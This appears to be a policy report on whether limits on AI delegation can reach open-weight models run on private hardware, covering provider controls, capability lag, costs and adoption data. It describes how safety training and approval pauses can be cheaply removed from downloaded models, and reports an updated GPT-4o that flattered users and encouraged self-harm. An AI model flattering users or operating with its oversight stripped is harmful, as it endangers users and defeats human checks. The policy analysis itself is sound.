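# Open-weight models and locally run agents: can limits on AI delegation reach them?

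## What delegation to AI is, and what changes when no provider is involved

Delegation to AI means handing work or decisions to an AI system that handles them with little or no human input. An insurer might use one to read claims and pay or reject them. A freelancer might use one to write, test and publish a program overnight. Some researchers want the law to limit delegation by forbidding or capping certain kinds, or by requiring a person to supervise. Such a limit is easiest to picture when the AI runs as an online service, because users then reach the system through a company. But many capable models also run on users' own machines without such a company, and it is much less clear that a limit could reach those users.

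### Models, weights and agents

These systems are built around a model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to turn inputs such as text into useful outputs. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve its outputs. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-weight" for a model whose weights the public can download, and distinguishes this from "open source", which usually also means sharing the training code and data under a permissive licence. Meta's Llama models, for example, have downloadable weights but restrictive licence terms. The difference matters little for limits on delegation, since the weights are enough to run the model. A closed model's weights stay on the servers of the developer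 or a licensed host, and users send requests over the internet. The company that answers those requests is the provider.

Self-hosting means running a model on hardware the user controls, with no outside company serving it. Many people instead use open-weight models through a paid hosting company, which can monitor its customers or cut them off like any other provider. However, a customer who is cut off can still download the weights.

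A model by itself only produces answers. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a memory, and runs it in a loop. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, gives the model a goal, the model proposes a step, and the software executes the step and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished. Scaffolding runs as readily on a private computer as on a company's server.

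How much a user delegates depends on when, if ever, a human reviews the agent's work. At the insurer, a clerk might approve every step, read only the final decision, or never look at all. Approval of every step does not last long in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends checkpoints matched to how risky and reversible each action is, with looser approval for agents that have proved reliable. Supervision also costs money, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that it reduces the autonomy people want from agents. A rule that demands human approval can also produce little careful review, because people start to approve by habit if requests arrive too often, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). The same paper warns that an organisation may end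 up keeping a human in the chain mainly to take the blame.

### Why some authors want limits

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for limits in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe a slow loss of human influence that could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden event, such as an AI system seizing control or a criminal using one to build a weapon.

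Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human wants for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also cannot run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Firms need workers, so they pay wages, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60% of US output. People then influence what firms produce by spending those wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

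If AI does the work instead, that dependence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a government that keeps humans in its administration or army fears falling behind a rival. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the profits on influencing law and public opinion, which spreads the pressure to other institutions. By the end of the process, people could no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and might be unable to regain that power.

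This is an argument from incentives, and it depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people across most kinds of work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as their shared assumption. The size of the effect is also hard to measure so far, and Kulveit and colleagues call for new statistics, such as how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

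Their remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular fields, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets. They describe such measures as stopgaps and do not expect them to hold for long. The more value is lost to a limit, the more a company gains by getting round it, and a country that adopts limits alone may fall behind countries that do not.

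The argument concerns the total amount of delegation. One hobbyist with an unsupervised agent barely changes who holds influence in an economy, whereas one person who gets help with a biological weapon could cause a disaster. A limit on delegation could therefore miss a fair number of people and still be mostly effective, provided that those people do not outcompete the people it restricts. That condition is important because, on this account, competition drives the whole process.

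The argument also does not depend on where the model runs. An insurer that replaces its clerks with a closed model reduces human involvement just as much as one that uses an open-weight model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave systemic and loss-of-control risks off their list because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes those risks worse than closed release does. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models, so they have an interest in the answer. But if the paper is right, open weights differ from closed models in this debate because limits are hard to enforce on people who have the weights.

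### What a provider can do, and what a download ends

A provider can identify the people who use its model, monitor what they do, refuse their requests, update the model, and revoke access. For example, the US company Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse of Claude Fable 5, a closed model it released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and responses and block those that look like dangerous hacking. When researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which customers did not have to install and could not decline. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

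None of this applies to a copy on someone else's computer. A developer or download site may have a record of who first obtained the weights, but that person can pass them to anyone. Tse and colleagues note that after release a developer cannot observe how people use the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source.

Refusal takes slightly more effort to remove. Users can avoid filters outside the model by not running them. Refusals trained into the weights take further training to undo, but this is cheap. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, and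 that developers can only hope to make the process tedious.

Most of this research concerns dangerous requests, but a limit on delegation would have to block ordinary tasks that are harmless in themselves, such as processing an insurance claim. The safeguard would need to be something like a forced pause until a person approves, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that developers build into agents. On a self-hosted agent, the pause is part of the scaffolding, so the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and for whom it acts) can delete it without changing the weights.

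Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's ability to update and revoke two of its models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because people who prefer the old version can keep it even if OpenAI publishes a corrected one. Websites that host downloads can also take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual users, but copies that people have already saved keep working.

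### One letter to one company

An episode from June 2026 shows how much a government can do when a provider exists. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

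The government was concerned about the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was, but complied. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. General access returned on 1 July.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely relied on its export regulations, which allow it to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. He describes this as the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model, and doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. The order still took effect because one company controlled access to the model and chose to comply.

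It was also very blunt. The letter restricted who could use the models but not what they delegated. Anthropic could not apply even a simple distinction like nationality on the day. A limit on delegation would require a provider to tell supervised work from unsupervised work, which is much harder.

If the model had had open weights, a letter from the department to its developer might have prevented the next release, but it could not have disabled existing copies. According to Tech Policy Press, open-weight models have so far escaped export licensing because nobody can contain them once they are released. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws that had worried the government. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series known for its downloadable weights.

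### What existing rules cover, and what policing would involve

Few general limits on delegation exist today. Most of those under discussion are proposals, like those of Kulveit and colleagues, and government rules for the most capable models apply to the companies that develop them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act will place similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027, the trade news site The Paypers reported in November 2026. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, made voluntary commitments in the White House accord of September 2026 to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in December. A person who only downloads a model and runs an agent on it has no duties under any of these. Toh and Jain find that developers' own safety policies,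 and rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation, also set out what developers must do but contain little on who else may have the capability. The EU AI Act is a partial exception, since its human oversight rules also cover some professional users.

A limit that reached self-hosted agents would need to be new law, such as one requiring a person to approve the decision before an agent rejects an insurance claim. Someone would have to enforce that law by detecting that delegation is happening, identifying the operator, proving a breach, and stopping or punishing it.

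If the insurer uses a closed model, detection can begin with the provider, whose servers may show thousands of claims passing through at night with no human message in between. This is only a hint, because the provider cannot tell whether a clerk reads the results the next morning in another program. If the insurer hosts the model itself, the only outward sign is the letters that claimants receive. An inspector would need a complaint or a tip from an employee, or would have to notice that the firm decides far more claims than its staff could read.

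Identifying the operator is easy here because the insurer's name is on the letter. It is difficult when an agent trades, sells or publishes under an invented name. A provider's customer records may then be the only link to a real person, and no such records exist for a self-hosted agent.

A violation can be hard to prove even when the operator is known. When an insurer uses a provider's model, the provider has logs that can serve as independent evidence for as long as it keeps them. An insurer that hosts its own model holds the logs itself and can edit or delete them, unless another law requires it to preserve them. The inspector also has to show that a human did not really consider a decision, and a record of approvals does not settle whether one did.

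A provider can stop an agent by closing an account. Without a provider, the authorities must act against the operator, the hardware, or the agent's dealings with the outside world. The threat of punishment may work well on an insurer, however it runs its models, because it has a licence and assets to lose. An anonymous operator in another country has much less reason to fear punishment. Restricting an agent doesn't always require identifying its operator, however. For example, a bank can freeze the account that an agent pays from without knowing who runs the agent or whether any human approved the payments.

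## What can be run on private hardware, and what it costs

Anyone who can pay for a server can now run open-weight models capable of the work that a limit on delegation would restrict, so self-hosting could weaken such a limit. The best open-weight models match closed models released some months earlier. Smaller ones run on a single gaming card but are considerably less capable.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

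Researchers express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a capability lag, the number of months the best open-weight models take to match the best closed models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A single benchmark covers only a few skills and stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, so many estimates combine several into an index.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged 8 index points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

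The test favors open-weight models. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When it required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose to six months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made a simpler and more recent calculation. For each open-weight model, he looked up the first day on which a public closed model had matched its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

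These figures depend on the date, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Such swings make it risky to extend a trend. Dborin predicted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days that day.

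The lag also varies by skill. For computer hacking and defence, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares closed models with Z.AI's GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports earlier tests of GLM-5.2. That model matched closed models four months older on short, self-contained tasks, but only matched a model almost seven months older on a simulated 32-step attack across a company network. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. It also cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the US government's equivalent body, put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4,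 about eight months behind across all its tests.

Another reason for the disagreement is that developers can see some tests in advance. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions are mostly secret. The likely reason is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily on tasks that resemble the public benchmarks. Epoch AI suspects this too, and warns that its four-month figure may therefore be too low. Part of the difference may also come from the testing itself, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the score.

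Real work is more like a private benchmark, because the developer has not tuned the model for it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own mix of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. For delegation, a lag of six months or more is probably more realistic than three.

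All these estimates compare public models, but developers of closed models finish them well before selling them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, and they use a delay of 114 days for Fable 5. Adding 114 days to Raschka's 93 would put Kimi K3.1 Pro almost seven months behind what a leading company had in-house, although Moonshot must also have had its model for some time before publishing it. Some closed models are never released. These unreleased models matter less for limits on delegation than for cyber defence, because a company that obeys a limit cannot buy them either.

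### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it, usually graphics processors (GPUs). The memory needed is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. At 16 bits, a parameter takes up 2 bytes. Users can round the parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte, which cuts the memory to a quarter and usually reduces accuracy a little.

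Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At 4 bits, the calculation is:

2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

According to Composio's *GLM 5.2 vs Kimi K3* (2026), GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. It needs 372 gigabytes, while a model with 35 billion parameters needs 17.5 gigabytes.

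An agent also needs memory for the text it is working on. Kimi K3 can take in up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so a machine for K3 needs well over 1.4 terabytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte B300 chips has enough. GLM-5.2 fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, a type that has been common in data centres for several years. The 35-billion-parameter model fits on an RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes.

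Memory also limits speed. To produce each token, the chip has to read every weight it uses from memory, so one agent's maximum speed is the memory's reading speed divided by the size of those weights. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 gigabytes per second. If a model used all 17.5 gigabytes of its weights for each token, the card could produce at most about 100 tokens per second.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion, or 1.5 gigabytes, at a time. This raises the ceiling to 1,200 tokens per second. Real speeds are well below these ceilings, but even 150 tokens per second is much faster than anyone can read and adds up to 13 million tokens a day.

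### What an agent costs to run for a day

A machine's daily cost is its price divided by the number of days it lasts, plus a day's electricity. An RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI, but chip prices change quickly and large buyers negotiate their own, so the table below uses round, assumed prices. The other assumptions are that electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that a gaming PC lasts three years and draws 0.8 kilowatts, and that a server lasts four years and draws 10 kilowatts for GLM-5.2 or 15 kilowatts for Kimi K3.

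| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Machine and assumed price | Machine cost per day | Cost per agent-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 17.5 GB | Gaming PC, $5,000 | About $8 | About $8 with one agent |
| GLM-5.2 | 372 GB | Server with eight 80 GB chips, $250,000 | About $220 | About $11 with 20 agents |
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 TB | Server with eight 288 GB chips, $500,000 | About $410 | About $21 with 20 agents |

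The gaming PC's $5,000 price, spread over three years, comes to about $4.60 a day, and running it day and night adds about $3.80 a day in electricity. A server costs much less per agent when several agents share it, because the chips can read the weights once and use them to produce a token for each agent. Staff, cooling and repairs would add to the cost. Idle time would add even more, since a server that works half the day costs almost twice as much per task.

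An operator with one agent would pay about $410 a day to run Kimi K3 privately and would do better to pay a hosting company, which brings back a provider. A firm with enough work to keep a server busy has much less reason to use a hosting company.

Hosted prices give a rough check on these estimates. AISI calculated the cost of a 100-million-token attempt to attack its simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek has since raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, in August, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). These prices are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through the attack.

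As a service, the strongest open-weight model is no cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Still, unless one agent has a large server to itself, every figure here is well below a skilled worker's daily pay in a rich country, so cost alone would not stop many firms from running unsupervised agents privately.

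### What each kind of hardware can do

Users give up more ability by running a model on smaller hardware than by choosing an open-weight model over a closed one. In Mozilla's September 2026 figures, the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by three points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The best model that runs on one server trailed by ten points, and the best on one GPU by 23. That last gap is large for this index. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first became available, it and four leading closed models were all within five points of each other, according to the scores Willison lists.

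Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that fit on one gaming card matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3). That puts the lag at about 10 to 12 months, at the upper end of the older range. The score is for Alibaba's hosted version, so a copy rounded to 4 bits might do slightly worse.

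The length of task an agent can finish is a more direct measure of how much work someone could hand over than an index score is. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation group METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance at a task that takes a skilled newcomer two hours, though the agent usually finishes faster.

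METR has measured few open-weight models. The latest one in its updates, which run to May 2026, is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, with a horizon of about an hour. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimates that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months in that data, so the lag means closed models handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models do. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which would put the best open-weight models of the time at about seven hours.

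The same lag makes a bigger difference when progress is faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours for public models. At that pace, open-weight models would be at about 12 hours with a 4.4-month lag and about six with an eight-month lag. So the best ones probably have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about a full working day, although this is an extrapolation and METR has not measured it.

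Most jobs are harder than METR's tasks in some ways. The tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while ordinary work often depends on other people and on knowing a project's history. A 50% chance of success is also too low for much of what firms would want to delegate, and models can reliably complete only shorter tasks.

Open-weight models are further behind on professional work. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on an expert-graded benchmark of such work, which means it should win about 63% of comparisons. The gap is much wider for very long documents. In a test that hid several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. This matters for agents because earlier steps and results accumulate in the text the model works from during a long task.

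Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, links AISI's result on the longer attacks to a broader weakness of open-weight models, which can look strong but sometimes generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the results on private benchmarks are consistent with his claim.

Even so, open-weight models can do some highly skilled work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

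Much delegated work is also far easier than these tests. An agent that handles a thousand simple insurance claims, for example, is repeating a task that may take a clerk minutes. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will spread in this kind of repetitive automation.

An insurer that ignored a limit would not need the best model. It would be competing with insurers that use better models but pay people to check the decisions. An older model without paid reviewers could easily be cheaper on routine claims, but on complicated claims its mistakes might cost more than the wages it saves, especially if the model were small enough to run on one gaming card.

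### Why published weights can improve after release

Users can make a downloaded model more capable than it was when tested at release, either by training its weights further or by running it with better software.

Further training of a published model is called fine-tuning. An insurer could fine-tune a general model on its past claims and get better decisions on new claims than general benchmarks would predict. This costs far less than training a model from the start, because the published weights already provide most of the abilities the task requires. People also use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety training.

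Better agent software can make a model more useful without changing its weights. Cloutier and colleagues report that in late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks but did not give users a better experience. They attribute this to Anthropic's work on the software around its model. Users can often combine such software with other models. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 works with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Anthropic's improvements to it can also benefit people who run open-weight models.

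Operators can also run an agent several times and keep the best result. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because failures tend to cluster on the same tasks. METR found that on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the mixed group, and only if the operator can recognise a good result.

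Tests run when a model is released can miss some of what it can do. AISI thinks its own results slightly understate the capabilities of open-weight models, because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

The lag may still not shrink, because closed developers are also improving their models and software, and Interconnects suggests that they could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. But a task that is too hard for a downloaded model today may become feasible a year later, even if nobody publishes new weights. A rule based only on a model's abilities at release would not account for that change.

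## Who runs open-weight models themselves, and why

An insurer that keeps a server busy can run a strong open-weight model for much less than it pays its clerks. Use of open-weight models grew very quickly in 2026, but most of the figures that show this come from companies that host models for others. There is much less data on people who run the models themselves, so it is hard to find out how many companies do this.

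### Three ways to run an open-weight model

The simplest way to use an open-weight model is to pay a hosting company by the token, and that company can see a lot about how its customers use models. Databricks, for example, sells data software to businesses, and its customers reach AI models through a product called Unity Gateway. It publishes charts showing which models these customers use, how many tokens go through each, and how much a typical user spends in a week. The spending chart covers only human users, so Databricks evidently has some way to tell people's accounts from automated ones.

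A customer who wants more control can rent a machine from a cloud company and install the model on it. The cloud company knows who pays, which chips the customer rents, how heavily they are used, and how much data goes in and out. It does not normally see the model, the text it processes or the agent's instructions. The company could often access these because it controls the hardware, but its contracts usually forbid that, and some recent chips can keep a customer's data encrypted in memory while processing it.

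Suppose an insurer rents eight chips from a cloud provider and runs an open-weight model on them all night. The provider cannot tell whether the model is deciding claims by itself or summarising files for clerks to read in the morning. The provider can still switch the chips off if the authorities tell it which customer to disconnect.

If the insurer owns the machine, no outside company can report on the model or switch it off remotely. Some companies keep their own servers in rented data-centre space, but the building's owner mostly supplies power, cooling and a network connection, and knows even less than a cloud company about what the servers do.

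### What the usage figures count

Much of the public data comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of hosted models. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten busiest models by tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. Agents now account for 80% of the tokens, about seven times what people use directly, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an investment firm's report on business use of AI. These figures are good evidence that agents run on open-weight models at a large scale, but they cover only models hosted on companies' servers.

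The same is true of other services that route or host requests. Vercel, which helps developers build websites, found that open-weight models' share of its AI traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, 2026). At Databricks, the share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, 2026). The Databricks data comes from more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026), but the chart comparing open-weight and closed models counts only models that Databricks hosts.

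These services probably attract customers who like to compare models and prices, so the shift may look larger among them than it is overall. In spending data from Ramp, a business payments company, only 6.1% of businesses that spend money on AI paid a platform that serves open-weight models in July, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026).

Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimates in a report that open-weight models account for 19% of companies' AI usage but only 4% of their spending on models. Price explains the difference. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, gives the average price of a million tokens as $0.13 for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, open-weight models would account for about 4% of spending if they processed 19% of tokens.

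Three companies hold about 88% of the market, according to another widely quoted figure. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) describes this as their share of American companies' API usage (an API lets one program send requests to another). The number matches the total of Menlo's figures for the previous year, when Anthropic had 40% of companies' API spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In Menlo's new report, the three have 55%, 31% and 9%, or 95% together.

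More than 5% of AI use may be out of these companies' reach. A company that runs a model on its own server pays no API fees, so it could process a billion tokens a day without changing the 95% figure.

Even the hosted market is hard to measure. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and relies mainly on what hosting companies choose to disclose. One of them, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day just for models that customers have customised, and Lambert expects its total to be well above 100 trillion. That would be more than 3,000 trillion a month, which exceeds Menlo's estimate of about 2,900 trillion for all open-weight models. The two figures may cover different groups of customers, but at least one could also be badly wrong.

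### Surveys of companies' own hardware

A few surveys have directly measured where companies run their AI. In a November 2026 survey by the research firm Omdia, 55% of companies chose hardware on their own premises for at least part of their AI, according to Technical Review Middle East's *On-premises AI infrastructure surges amid sovereignty concerns*. In a June survey by Broadcom, 56% were running models in production on private infrastructure or planned to (Blake, 2026, *AI Hardware Survey*).

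These percentages are weak evidence of how common self-hosted agents are. A factory that uses a small image-recognition system to spot faulty parts would count towards Omdia's 55%, even if its office staff use Claude for everything else. Many of the projects are also at an early stage. Only 23% of Omdia's respondents said they already had AI models delivering value. Both sponsors also have a commercial interest in the findings. Schneider Electric, which paid for Omdia's survey, makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, and Broadcom sells software for private clouds.

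VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) asked what companies might buy next and got very different results. Of the 62 companies that planned to adopt a new AI platform within a year and named one, 8% (about five) were considering their own GPU cluster and 5% (about three) were considering open-source software they would manage themselves. The exact percentages mean little with so few companies, but 31% were considering Google Cloud and 31% Oracle's cloud, and that gap is too wide to be an accident of the small sample. Both sets of results could be right if many companies keep some AI on their own machines but put most new work in the cloud.

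Developers use open-weight models more than companies' spending would suggest. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, so some of the 79% are only experimenting. The 79% figure also doesn't separate developers who run a model themselves from those who use a hosted copy.

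### Why people choose open weights, and when they need their own machine

Most reasons for choosing an open-weight model are not reasons to run it on one's own hardware.

Cost is one reason to use open models. Agents use far more tokens than people who chat with a model, and much of what agents do is easy. Dhruv Amin, whose company makes an AI tool for building apps, told Gillin that firms using the best models for everything are "chartering a jet to cross the street." *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models* (Morgan, 2026) describes a financial technology company that spent 60% of its annual budget for a closed model in three months. The company then sent most of its routine engineering work to open models and cut its token costs by 30%.

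A hosting company can offer these savings too, and often larger ones, because it shares each machine among many customers. A company with its own server has to keep it busy to save money, and few do. In VentureBeat's survey, 81% of companies with AI in production said the GPUs they used sat idle at least half the time. On a machine the company owned, that much idle time would at least double the hardware cost of each task. So a company that only wants cheaper tokens will usually go to a host.

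Confidentiality is a stronger reason to own the hardware. The companies in Omdia's survey that kept AI on their own premises most often gave data privacy and security as the main reason (30%), ahead of reliability (22%) and legal compliance (21%). *The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026) describes the worry that employees will paste customer proposals or internal reports into a public tool without knowing where the text goes. Some hosts promise not to keep the text, which is enough for some customers but not for Marble (2026), who writes in *There is minimal downside to switching to open models* that he would not trust the companies serving open models with clients' data as readily as he trusts Anthropic or OpenAI. For someone like him, giving up closed models makes self-hosting more attractive.

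Companies also worry about depending on a supplier that could raise prices or disappear. The World Economic Forum article, by an employee of the AI company Reflection, treats market concentration as a risk in itself. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June showed that customers can lose a closed model within hours. But a company that uses an open-weight model through a host can usually switch to another, since several offer the same weights. It needs its own machine only if it fears that every host might refuse to serve it, for example because it is under sanctions.

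Developers who customise models rarely need their own hardware either. 观察者网 reports that the share of AI developers who train models further rose from 6% to 10% in a year, and that 91% of them rely on outside partners. For instance, the American coding company Cursor built on a Chinese open-weight model and used Fireworks to run it during training.

The last common reason is that closed models refuse some requests and their providers impose conditions on users. Marble decided to stop using Claude when Anthropic began asking for proof of identity, and he also complains about recent models' safeguards. Security investigators run into refusals too, because they may need to show the model an attacker's code. Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than 3 million models, turned to an open model to investigate an intrusion.

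A limit on delegation would make this last reason much more important. If closed providers and hosts had to block or report unsupervised work, a private machine would let people delegate that work without being blocked or reported, which no law-abiding host could offer. Today's figures come from a market without such a limit, so they cannot show how many people would switch.

### What discourages self-hosting

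A company that runs its own model has to do the work a hosting company would otherwise do. When Mozilla and SlashData asked developers about the difficulties of using open models, 27% named computing costs, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and updates, and 23% deployment complexity. Only 12% reported no major difficulty.

Cost is the most common complaint, but it does not seem to be why developers stop using open models. Former users mentioned cost about as often as current users did, but they mentioned operational problems more often. Mozilla also found that large companies were no better at closing the gap in production use, and concluded that the shortage is of good tools rather than money. Similarly, 33% of Omdia's respondents said a lack of in-house expertise was holding back full deployment.

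Hardware can also be slow to arrive. Blake reports waits of 12 to 18 months for companies that ordered Nvidia's B200 chips in May 2026. A large company buying its own servers to escape a new limit might wait a year or more, unless it already had servers or could settle for older chips.

Then there are the legal and security duties. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, points out that an organisation hosting its own model becomes responsible for access controls, monitoring, fixing vulnerabilities and complying with privacy law. It may also have no supplier that has promised to cover the cost of legal claims over what the model produces. These burdens help explain why more than a third of large companies in a survey by the investment firm a16z preferred closed models, a preference that The Decoder describes as growing. (a16z has invested in OpenAI.)

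Today, these burdens discourage self-hosting most among the operators who would be easiest to regulate anyway. An insurer has to worry about privacy law and lawsuits, so it has good reason to pay a host. But someone who runs an agent under a false name and doesn't intend to obey the rules can ignore compliance, monitoring and indemnities.

### Individuals and small groups

Individuals usually run models with free software such as Ollama, which downloads and starts a model with a single command. Morgan, Ollama's chief executive, says that about 10 million developers use it each month, that it processes trillions of tokens a day, and that it is installed on desktops at 85% of Fortune 500 companies.

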